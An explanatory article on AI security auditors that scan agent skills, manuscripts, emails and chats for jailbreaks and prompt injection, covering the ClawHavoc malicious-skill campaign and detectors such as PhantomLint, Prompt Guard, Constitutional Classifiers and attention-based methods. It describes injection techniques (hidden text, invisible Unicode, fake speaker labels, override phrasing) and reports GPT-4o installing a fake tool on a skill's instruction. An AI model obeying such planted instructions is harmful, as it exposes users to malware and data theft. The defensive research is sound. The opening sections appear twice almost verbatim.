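# AI security auditors that scan submitted content for jailbreaks and social engineering

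## What does an AI security auditor read, and what is it looking for?

An AI security auditor is an AI system that inspects content from outside parties and reports attempts to manipulate people or language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The auditor reads each submission before others use it. A submission may be a manuscript, an email, a web page, a chat message or an add-on for an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, open files or send messages. Antivirus software mostly looks for harmful code, while the auditor also looks for harmful requests written in ordinary language, which may involve no code.

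Events on ClawHub in early 2026 show why anyone would want an AI security auditor. ClawHub is the public marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can run commands and change files there. The add-ons, called agent skills, are folders built around a file named SKILL.md, which holds written instructions. Some also include scripts. An agent first sees a short description of a skill and, if it fits the task, loads the full text into its context window (everything the model works from at that moment) and acts on it (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

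The security firm Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, in a campaign Koi named ClawHavoc. The attackers offered cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and Google Workspace connectors, with professional-looking documentation. Under prerequisites, they wrote that the skill needed a helper program from an outside site, but the program was malware. On Macs it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month to copy passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A user could carry out the fake setup by hand, or an agent could do it unaided. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, describes early ClawHub skills whose prerequisites included instructions for the agent itself to download and run the program.

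VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) tied 314 malicious skills to a single publisher. VirusTotal scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and one of these skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, passed them all. The archive contained almost no code to detect, and VirusTotal described the skill's workflow as the malware.

Other counts of the campaign are higher. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them from the publisher that VirusTotal had singled out. Antiy CERT searched the marketplace's whole history, including packages its operators had already removed, whereas Koi counted the packages available when it looked. By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

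To publish on ClawHub, the attackers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), they also inflated download counts and ratings, and no marketplace tied a publication to a verified identity. Nobody could therefore have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance, which left only the submissions themselves to judge.

### Who is the target?

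A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a user jailbreaks a cooking chatbot by persuading it to recommend films when its developer has instructed it not to.

Prompt injection is text placed in content a model reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, which makes it similar to a jailbreak. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model reads on behalf of an innocent user.

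Social engineering means getting a person or a model to do something harmful through false trust, authority, urgency or similar pressure. The term comes from fraud against people, but it overlaps with other kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. It helps for an auditor to ask who the content is meant to fool.

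Suppose a skill converts recipe measurements, and its author adds a line asking any agent that reads the file to end every reply with the word "parsley". That line targets the model, and the user may never find out where the word came from. If the author instead writes, on the page where people choose skills, that a national board of cooks requires everyone to register by Friday, the target is the person. The false authority and the deadline would work just as well if AI did not exist. The author might also direct the agent to tell the user that conversions require a paid "spoon licence". This targets the person through the model, because someone who would doubt a stranger's web page gets the demand from their own assistant.

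The ClawHub attackers tried to deceive both the model and its user. Trend Micro examined 39 skills, most of them also on Koi's list, that required users to install a fake command-line tool. When OpenClaw ran on the older model GPT-4o, it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. When it ran on the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5, it identified the trick and stopped. Trend Micro doesn't give the number of trials, so these results are observations about two models, not measured rates. Once the malware ran, it displayed a fake dialogue box to get the user's password. An auditor that looked only for text addressed to a model, or only for fraud against people, would have missed part of this attack.

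### Why position does not separate instructions from data

An application that uses a language model typically joins the developer's instructions and outside content into one prompt. The developer means the first part as orders and the second as material to work on, but the model may not treat them that way. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which parts of the text have authority. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text asking for approval, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

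David C's title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database through a channel that it never interprets as a command. David C knows of no equivalent for language models. Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, or mark outside content as data, but he thinks these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable as the database attack is.

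Skills make the problem worse because they consist entirely of instructions. Etteib and colleagues argue that the main defences against prompt injection all depend on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Some developers train models to ignore commands in the data, but a skill's commands are the reason the user installed it. Others split the work between a model that plans actions and an isolated model that reads untrusted content, but a skill is useful only if the planning model reads it.

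A third type of defence monitors attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of the input influences the model's next prediction. A command hidden in a plain document tends to draw more attention than the rest of the text, but a skill contains dozens of legitimate commands that draw attention too. Etteib and colleagues ranked the passages of 21 malicious test skills by the attention they drew from a small model. The planted passage came first in only 19% of the skills but was among the top ten in 95%, so attention can still narrow the search but can't reliably identify the planted passage by itself. The sample is small, and the researchers had inserted the attacks themselves.

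So the auditor has to judge whether an instruction belongs in a skill, since its presence alone is not evidence of an attack. According to Koc and colleagues, a skill's trustworthiness depends on the relationship between its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works. An instruction to delete old files would be expected in a disk-cleaning skill but alarming in the recipe converter.

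### Where auditors work

Skill marketplaces offer the most public evidence, and their operators usually run or commission the scans. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them. ClawHub used VirusTotal and its own language-model reviewer, Skills.sh used several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applied more than 50 fixed rules. The ClawHub dataset covered 67,453 skills by 31 May 2026, a volume that makes automation hard to avoid. A user or employer can also scan a skill just before the agent loads it. Etteib and colleagues design for this case and assume that the scanner must decide in under a second, using only the skill's own files.

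When a marketplace scanner misses a malicious skill, the attacker gains the agent's access on every machine where someone installs that skill. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available after the first clean-up, with 14,285 downloads in total. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills. The attackers cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. I would not read either number as a count of victims, because the ClawHavoc attackers faked download figures. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes an infected skill that was still in a public directory after three automated security services had each passed it.

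## What does an AI security auditor read, and what is it looking for?

An AI security auditor is an AI system that inspects content from outside parties and reports attempts to manipulate a person or a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads each submission before others use it. A submission may be a manuscript, an email, a web page, a chat message or an add-on for an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, open files or send messages. The auditor looks for harmful code, as antivirus software mostly does, and also for harmful requests written in ordinary language, which may involve no code.

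Events in early 2026 on ClawHub, the public marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, show why anyone would want an AI security auditor. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands and change files there. Its add-ons, called agent skills, are folders built around a file of written instructions named SKILL.md, and some also include scripts. According to Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) in *ClawHub Security Signals*, an agent first sees a short description of a skill. If the description fits the task, the agent loads the full text into its context window (everything the model works from at that moment) and acts on it.

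The security firm Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named that campaign ClawHavoc. The attackers offered cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and connectors for Google Workspace, with professional-looking documentation. They listed a helper program from an outside site as a prerequisite, but the program was malware. On Macs it was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month to copy passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A user could carry out the fake setup by hand, or an agent could do it unaided. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes early ClawHub skills in which the prerequisite block contained instructions for the agent itself to fetch and run the program.

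VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) tied 314 malicious skills to a single publisher. VirusTotal scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and none of them flagged one of these skills, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool. Its archive contained almost no code to flag, and VirusTotal described the workflow itself as the malware.

Other counts of the campaign are higher. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them from the publisher that VirusTotal had singled out. Antiy CERT searched the marketplace's whole history, including packages that its operators had already removed, whereas Koi counted only the packages available at the time. By 16 February, Koi had raised its figure to 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

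The attackers could publish easily because ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), they also inflated download counts and ratings, and because no marketplace tied publications to verified identities, nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Reviewers therefore had to judge the submissions themselves.

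### Who is the target?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a user jailbreaks a cooking chatbot by coaxing it into recommending films when its developer has instructed it not to.

Prompt injection is text placed in content a model reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, which makes it close to a jailbreak. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model reads on behalf of an innocent user.

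Social engineering means getting a person or a model to do something harmful through false trust, authority, urgency or similar pressure. The term comes from fraud against people, but it overlaps with prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. It helps an auditor to ask whom the attacker is trying to fool.

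A skill can target the model, a person, or a person through the model. For example, a recipe-conversion skill's author could add a line asking any agent that reads the file to end every reply with the word "parsley". This targets the model, and the user may never find out where the word came from. The author could target people directly by writing, on the page where they choose skills, that a national board of cooks requires everyone to register by Friday. The false authority and the deadline would work just as well if AI did not exist. The author could also direct the agent to tell the user that conversions require a paid "spoon licence". Because this demand comes from the user's own assistant, it may persuade someone who would doubt it on a stranger's web page.

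The ClawHub attackers combined text addressed to a model with fraud against people. Trend Micro examined 39 skills, overlapping heavily with Koi's list, that required a fake command-line tool. When OpenClaw ran on the older model GPT-4o, it either installed the tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. When it ran on the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5, it identified the trick and stopped. Trend Micro doesn't say how many trials it ran, so these observations don't establish a rate for either model. Once the malware ran, it displayed a fake dialogue box to get the person's password. An auditor that looked only for text addressed to a model, or only for fraud against people, would have missed part of this attack.

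### Why position does not separate instructions from data

An application that uses a language model typically joins the developer's instructions and outside content into one prompt. The developer intends the model to follow the instructions and treat the content only as material to work on, but the model may not keep to that distinction. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which text has authority. He gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate adds hidden text asking for approval, the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

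David C's title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent that attack by passing the form's contents to the database through a channel that it never interprets as a command. He sees no equivalent for language models. Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, or mark outside content as data, and he accepts that these measures make an attack harder. But he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

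Skills make the problem worse because they consist entirely of instructions. Etteib and colleagues argue that the main defences against prompt injection all depend on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Some developers train models to ignore commands that appear in data, but users install a skill for its commands. Others split the work between a model that plans actions and an isolated model that reads untrusted content, but a skill is useful only if it reaches the planning model.

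Another kind of defence monitors attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of the input influences the model's next prediction. A command hidden in a plain document tends to draw more attention than the text around it. In a skill, it stands out less because many legitimate commands draw attention too. Etteib and colleagues ranked the passages of 21 malicious test skills by the attention they drew from a small model. The planted passage came first in only 19% of the skills but was among the top ten in 95%, so attention can narrow the search but can't reliably identify the passage by itself. The sample is small, and the researchers had inserted the attacks themselves.

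The auditor therefore has to judge whether an instruction belongs in a skill, because its presence alone isn't evidence of anything. According to Koc and colleagues, a skill's trustworthiness depends on the relationship between its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent works. An instruction to delete old files is expected in a disk-cleaning skill but would be alarming in the recipe converter.

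### Where auditors work

There is plenty of public evidence from skill marketplaces, where the operator usually runs or commissions the scan. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared three marketplaces. ClawHub used VirusTotal and its own language-model reviewer, Skills.sh used several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applied more than 50 fixed rules. Automation is hard to avoid because there are so many skills to scan. By 31 May 2026, the dataset Koc and colleagues drew from ClawHub covered 67,453. A user or employer can also scan a skill just before the agent loads it. Etteib and colleagues design for this case and assume that the scanner has under a second to decide and can use only the skill's own files.

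When a marketplace scanner misses a malicious skill, the attacker can gain whatever access the agent has on every machine where someone installs it. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available after the first clean-up, with a total of 14,285 downloads. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of malicious skills. The attackers cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later. Neither download figure is a reliable count of victims, because the ClawHavoc attackers faked download figures. Several scanners can all miss the same malicious skill. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes an infected skill that was still in a public directory after three automated security services had each passed it.

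Conference organisers have their own reason to screen manuscripts, since some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their submissions. If the auditor misses these instructions, an undeserving paper can be accepted and take another paper's place.

The provider of the mailbox, or of the AI assistant that reads it, usually screens email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a message that looks like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. Partway through, the writer claims that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorised to take an employee's name and address from the mailbox and submit them to a compliance system. If the screener misses a message like this, a stranger can get private data. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

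Agents also read web pages and tool outputs (the text that a program or online service returns when the agent calls it). The agent's developer has to screen these between steps of a task. Fortune (2025) describes commands, invisible to a human visitor, that lead an agent to share the user's emails or drain a bank account. Koc and colleagues point out that even a tool's description can carry an attack, because agents may treat it as an instruction.

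In chat, the company that offers the model screens what its users type, mainly for jailbreaks. The harm from a missed jailbreak depends on what the developer wanted the model to refuse, which can be anything from an off-topic question to a request for help with a weapon.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Many scanners give each submission a score, and the operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the scanner flags a submission. The flags can then be wrong in two ways, and the standard measures keep these apart. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious. That is close to the share in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills. An invented scanner produces these counts:

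| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious submissions that the scanner flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless submissions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged submissions that are malicious, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three out of four alarms are therefore false, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, because harmless skills are so much more common than malicious ones. If 12% of the skills were malicious, roughly what Koi found in its first audit, the same scanner would have a precision of about 71%.

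Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Etteib and colleagues note that a false alarm blocks a legitimate skill and frustrates the user, while a miss exposes the agent to attack. For their scan of about 134,000 live skills, they chose a threshold that had produced no false alarms in calibration, because people would check every flag by hand and had limited time. The reviewers confirmed 131 of the 359 flagged skills as malicious, a precision of 36% by the definition above, or 59% if tools built for attacking others also count. The researchers report 83%, which matches neither figure and so cannot be the precision over all 359.

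Marketplace figures need similar care. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. When they compared flagged skills with the software projects around them, only 15 of 2,887 combinations of skill and project still looked suspicious. This suggests many false alarms, but it doesn't establish the scanners' exact precision, because an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill and the researchers treat their score as an aid to sorting alerts. Recall is even harder to measure on a live marketplace because it requires knowing how many malicious skills nobody flagged.

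## Which signals reveal a jailbreak or an injected instruction?

A scanner can search a submission for telltale wording and characters, score it with a trained classifier, measure how a model's internal activity changes as it processes the text, or check whether the submission's requests fit its stated purpose. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive to run. Each sometimes flags harmless text, but the kind of harmless text it flags differs.

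### Wording

Phrase lists take almost no compute to run. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a list for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Its patterns match commands to disregard earlier instructions, attempts to give the model a new role, and requests to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. A pattern may be a regular expression, which matches many variants of a phrase, or a rule that fires when certain keywords appear close together.

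The developer's instructions are already in the model's context window, so an attacker's simplest way to get different behaviour is to tell the model that those instructions no longer apply, or that it is now an assistant with other rules. Attackers also tend to name their intended reader. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) collected manuscripts with notes to AI reviewers and CVs with notes telling a model to recommend the candidate. A sentence addressed to language models stands out in a CV because a human recruiter has no use for it.

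Another signal is a fake speaker label. Chat applications label each message as coming from the developer, the user or the model, and an attacker can imitate these labels to make content look like a new message. *enclawed* (2026), a security layer for AI assistants, tags any line that starts with such a label to mark it as quoted material for the model.

A pattern matches only text that contains the characters it specifies. The chatbot framework therefore first normalises each text by converting variant characters to a standard form, collapsing repeated spaces and decoding passages in common encodings such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. This helps only if the software can undo the disguise the attacker used.

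A lot of harmless text contains the same wording. A security course quotes attack phrases, an interview transcript has speaker labels, and a code-review skill may begin by telling the agent to act as a senior engineer. In chat, someone who has changed their mind about dinner may tell the assistant to forget what they said earlier. Murray found six documents with visible suspicious prompts, including a blog post and an email in a public archive, and his paper quotes many more such prompts. A match is therefore a reason to look closer. A scanner that flags text on a match alone is prone to over-defence, which means flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks.

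### Characters and comments that readers do not see

Some characters take up no visible space. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes an outdated block of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The block duplicates the ordinary keyboard characters, but almost no font displays the duplicates. Security researchers have found that several leading models read them as normal text and follow instructions written in them. An attacker can therefore give the model instructions that the person approving the submission can't see.

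According to Help Net Security's *SkillSpector*, NVIDIA's free skill scanner of the same name flags zero-width characters, characters that reverse the direction of text, and look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one. Look-alikes can make a name seem familiar to a person even though software treats it as a different name. The scanner also flags directives in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers don't display.

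Software can find all of these quickly and reliably, because every character has a known number. Working out why they are there is harder. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside words, some emoji use another to combine several pictures, and documents that mix Arabic with English may need direction marks. Programmers often leave comments in web pages. A teacher might put an invisible marker in an assignment brief to recognise answers that students copied from a chatbot.

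Authors can also mark their documents with invisible characters to test later whether someone trained a model on them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters for this purpose. It found that 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document and a data file, but some of these may be visible in other programs. A scanner's list of invisible characters is therefore reliable only for the programs in which someone tested it.

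Even a defence can add invisible characters. *enclawed* strips zero-width characters from incoming text, then inserts one of its own before certain formatting marks to stop them from taking effect. A scanner that ran afterwards could flag those inserted characters. It would do better to check whether the hidden characters decode to a message, as a long run of them may but a single joiner inside an emoji does not.

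### Comparing a document's text with its appearance

Documents offer many more ways to hide text, such as white letters on a white page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) looked for hidden text on live websites by checking how each page appears in a browser, including each element's size, its contrast with the background and whether anything covers it. The study counted 851 injections in elements no more than a pixel wide or high, and 281 in elements that the page's code set not to display. This approach needs a separate test for each way of hiding text.

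Murray's tool, PhantomLint, needs no such list. It compares the text that software extracts from a document with the text that a person would see on the page. It goes through a PDF or web page one block of text at a time:

1. It compares the block with ten sample phrases, such as a request for a positive review. A small language model compares them by meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
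2. If part of the block resembles a sample phrase, the tool makes an image of the smallest area of the page that contains the block.
3. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, reads the image.
4. The tool lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the image. If they overlap with the suspicious passage, it reports a hidden prompt.

If a CV contains an instruction in white text for an AI recruiter to approve the candidate, the extracted text includes the instruction but the image shows an empty strip. The tool checks only a small area because the same words may appear in plain view elsewhere on the page. It also blurs low-contrast areas before OCR, because OCR can read almost-white letters that a person would miss.

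Murray built 26 documents covering nine ways of hiding text, and PhantomLint found the prompt in every one. He then ran it on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It flagged three (0.092%), all false alarms. In two, OCR had misread letters from outside the English alphabet, and in the third, the authors had deliberately used a very small font. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The test can't show whether the authors had removed them by then or the tool missed them.

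PhantomLint also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, and it flagged none of the six with visible prompts. But he had found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases already known from hidden prompts, and several of those phrases closely match the tool's own samples, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the tool would catch hidden prompts worded differently. It took about 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, which is fast enough for a conference but too slow for an agent about to load a skill.

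Hidden text is often innocent, since web pages conceal menus and labels for screen readers. PhantomLint avoids most of these false positives by flagging a passage only if it is both hidden and suspicious. Someone may still have a defensible motive for hiding a suspicious passage. One manuscript in Murray's collection contained a hidden note asking any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could catch reviewers who had a model do their reviewing. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the conference's rules.

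### What a trained detector learns

A phrase list contains only what its author thought of. A detector, which is a small trained classifier that scores a text for injection or jailbreak, learns from examples instead. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a widely available one, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It splits the text into tokens, processes them together and produces two raw scores, $b$ for benign and $m$ for malicious. A standard formula turns these into a probability:

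$$p(\text{malicious}) = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + e^{b}}$$

If $m$ is 2 and $b$ is −1, the probability is about 0.95, and the scanner flags the text if that exceeds its threshold. In training, the developer supplies labeled texts, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct label more probable.

A detector's training labels determine which signals it learns to detect. Meta labels a text malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to work. A request to forward someone's private emails falls outside this definition if the attacker phrases it as an ordinary task. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate label for embedded instructions that a model might follow by accident, but Meta dropped that label as too broad to be useful.

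The malicious examples come from public collections of injections and jailbreaks, from synthetic injections and from attacks on earlier versions of the detector. The benign examples include web text and ordinary instructions to language models, which teach the detector that an instruction isn't in itself an attack. Meta also penalized overconfident predictions on the benign examples. Without this penalty, a detector can learn the quirks of those texts and then mistake unfamiliar harmless writing for an attack.

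Meta credits the penalty with a large improvement on its private test set. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from 21.2% in the first version to 97.5% in the second. AUROC, a more common measure, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first version scored most attacks above most harmless texts, but enough harmless texts scored very high that keeping false positives to 1% required a threshold that missed most attacks.

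The detector processes at most 512 tokens at a time, about a page of English, which takes 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. A smaller version takes 19 milliseconds, with a recall of 88.7% on the same test. The user has to split longer submissions into segments, which the detector scores separately. It would give an instruction to delete old files the same score in a disk-cleaning skill as in a recipe converter, unless the rest of the segment showed which skill the instruction belonged to. Harmless text that resembles the malicious examples can also score high, and Meta recommends further training on an application's own material to reduce such errors.

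### Classifiers for jailbreaks in chat

A chat provider has to watch for dangerous subjects as well as attempts to override instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains classifiers for this. Its researchers start with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow or block. Their constitution for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

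A language model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase this material, or rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and add harmless questions collected by outside contractors. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples. The harmless categories are as important as the harmful ones because they keep the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

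One classifier reads the user's prompt. A second scores the model's reply after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this version was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

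Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper classifiers with many more harmless categories, this time for chemical weapons alone. They tested the guarded model on automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used techniques kept out of the training data. It blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was larger for chemistry questions, where harmless text looks most like the text the classifiers are meant to block. Because the attacks were generated, the test doesn't show how well this version would withstand people trying to beat it.

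Later testing showed that classifiers can miss attacks when they judge the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that scattered a harmful request among innocent material or had the model answer in coded terms, so that the prompt and the reply each seemed harmless on their own. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it.

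The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so its developers put a lighter check in front of it. This check was first a smaller language model, but in the final system it is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations (its internal numbers while producing a reply) and converts the sum into a probability. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger classifier.

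Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each system with a set of eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
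| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Its gain in security over the two middle systems is less certain because it rests on a handful of discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that apparent improvement came before the exchange classifier and the probe, since their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

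An exchange classifier requires both a prompt and a reply, so it suits a chat service. An auditor that inspects a skill or a manuscript before anyone uses it has only the submission.

### What a model pays attention to

An auditor can still run a model over the submission and observe its internal activity. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. *Attention Tracker* (2024) relies on a distraction effect, in which an injected command draws some heads' attention away from the user's instruction. For each head, the method computes a focus score:

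$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)}$$

Here, $A(I)$ is the last input token's attention to the user's instruction, and $A(D)$ is its attention to the data. If a head's attention is 0.3 to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, its score is 0.75. If an injection swaps these values, the score falls to 0.25. The method averages the scores of the heads that best separate clean from attacked examples, and flags the input if the average is low. The researchers chose those heads using trivial instructions and 30 machine-written sentences, and argued that the same heads would work on any data.

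In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested that claim on five models. The average AUROC was 0.97 on short texts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with injections inside long tool outputs. On those tasks, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In the one model they examined closely, about 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack, the opposite of what the method assumes.

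Kawasaki and Lee then gave each head its own weight, positive or negative, and trained these weights on AgentDojo examples. This raised the average to 0.94, but training on the machine-written sentences gave only 0.62. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 51 AgentDojo cases. Still, attention seems to contain useful evidence if the developer has examples from the setting where the scanner will run. Recording attention raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes on an input of 2,048 tokens.

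### How Locate-and-Judge narrows the search

Injections are even harder to detect in skills, because skills contain no separate data to compare with the instructions. When Etteib and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on skills from live marketplaces, its AUROC was 0.56. Their own method, Locate-and-Judge, uses attention only to choose which passages to examine more closely. It is based on the assumption that an injected command must attract a lot of attention to have any effect, even if legitimate commands attract more.

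A simple program first splits the skill into spans, such as headings, paragraphs, list items, code blocks and comments. The researchers' 762 laboratory skills produced 55,962 spans, an average of 73 each. A small language model with half a billion parameters then reads the whole skill, followed by a prompt to understand the operational instructions. In the prompt, the researchers also tell the model not to judge whether the skill is malicious, because they want only its attention weights.

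Each token $i$ in the skill gets a score:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l,h,q} a_{lh}(q, i)$$

In this formula, $a_{lh}(q, i)$ is the attention that token $q$ of the prompt gives to token $i$ of the skill, according to head $h$ in layer $l$. (A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own heads.) The sum runs over the last four layers, all their heads and all the prompt tokens that follow the skill. $N$ is the number of terms in the sum, so $A_i$ is an average. The score of a span $s$ is the sum over its tokens:

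$$S(s) = \sum_{i \in s} A_i$$

The method keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring spans. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to give a verdict on a text, reads each of these spans with a little of the surrounding text and returns the probability that the span contains a malicious instruction. The method flags the skill if any of these probabilities exceeds a threshold.

In the recipe converter, the steps for converting cups to grams may well draw more attention than the planted instruction for agents to end every reply with "parsley". If the planted line ranks seventh, it reaches the judge when $K$ is 10 but not when $K$ is 5. A larger $K$ catches more but takes more compute, because the judge accounts for most of it.

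When keyword rules chose the spans instead, the planted span was among the top ten in 18 of the 21 malicious test skills (86%), compared with 20 (95%) for attention. The keyword rules ranked the planted span first more often (48% against 19%), and the two methods tied at 86% for the top five. However large $K$ is, the keyword rules can't find a span that contains no keyword, because it never becomes a candidate. Etteib and colleagues add that an attacker can remove a keyword, but that the agent wouldn't follow an instruction that draws no attention. This argument holds only to the extent that the small reader attends to the same passages as the agent's own model, which is usually much larger.

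Finding the right span didn't guarantee a correct verdict. The judge flagged 12 of the 21 malicious skills when given ten spans per skill, 11 when given five, and 10 when it scored every span. It raised no false alarms on the 120 harmless skills in any run. Most of the misses happened because the judge cleared a planted span that the attention step had correctly passed on, so improving the judge would help more than improving the search.

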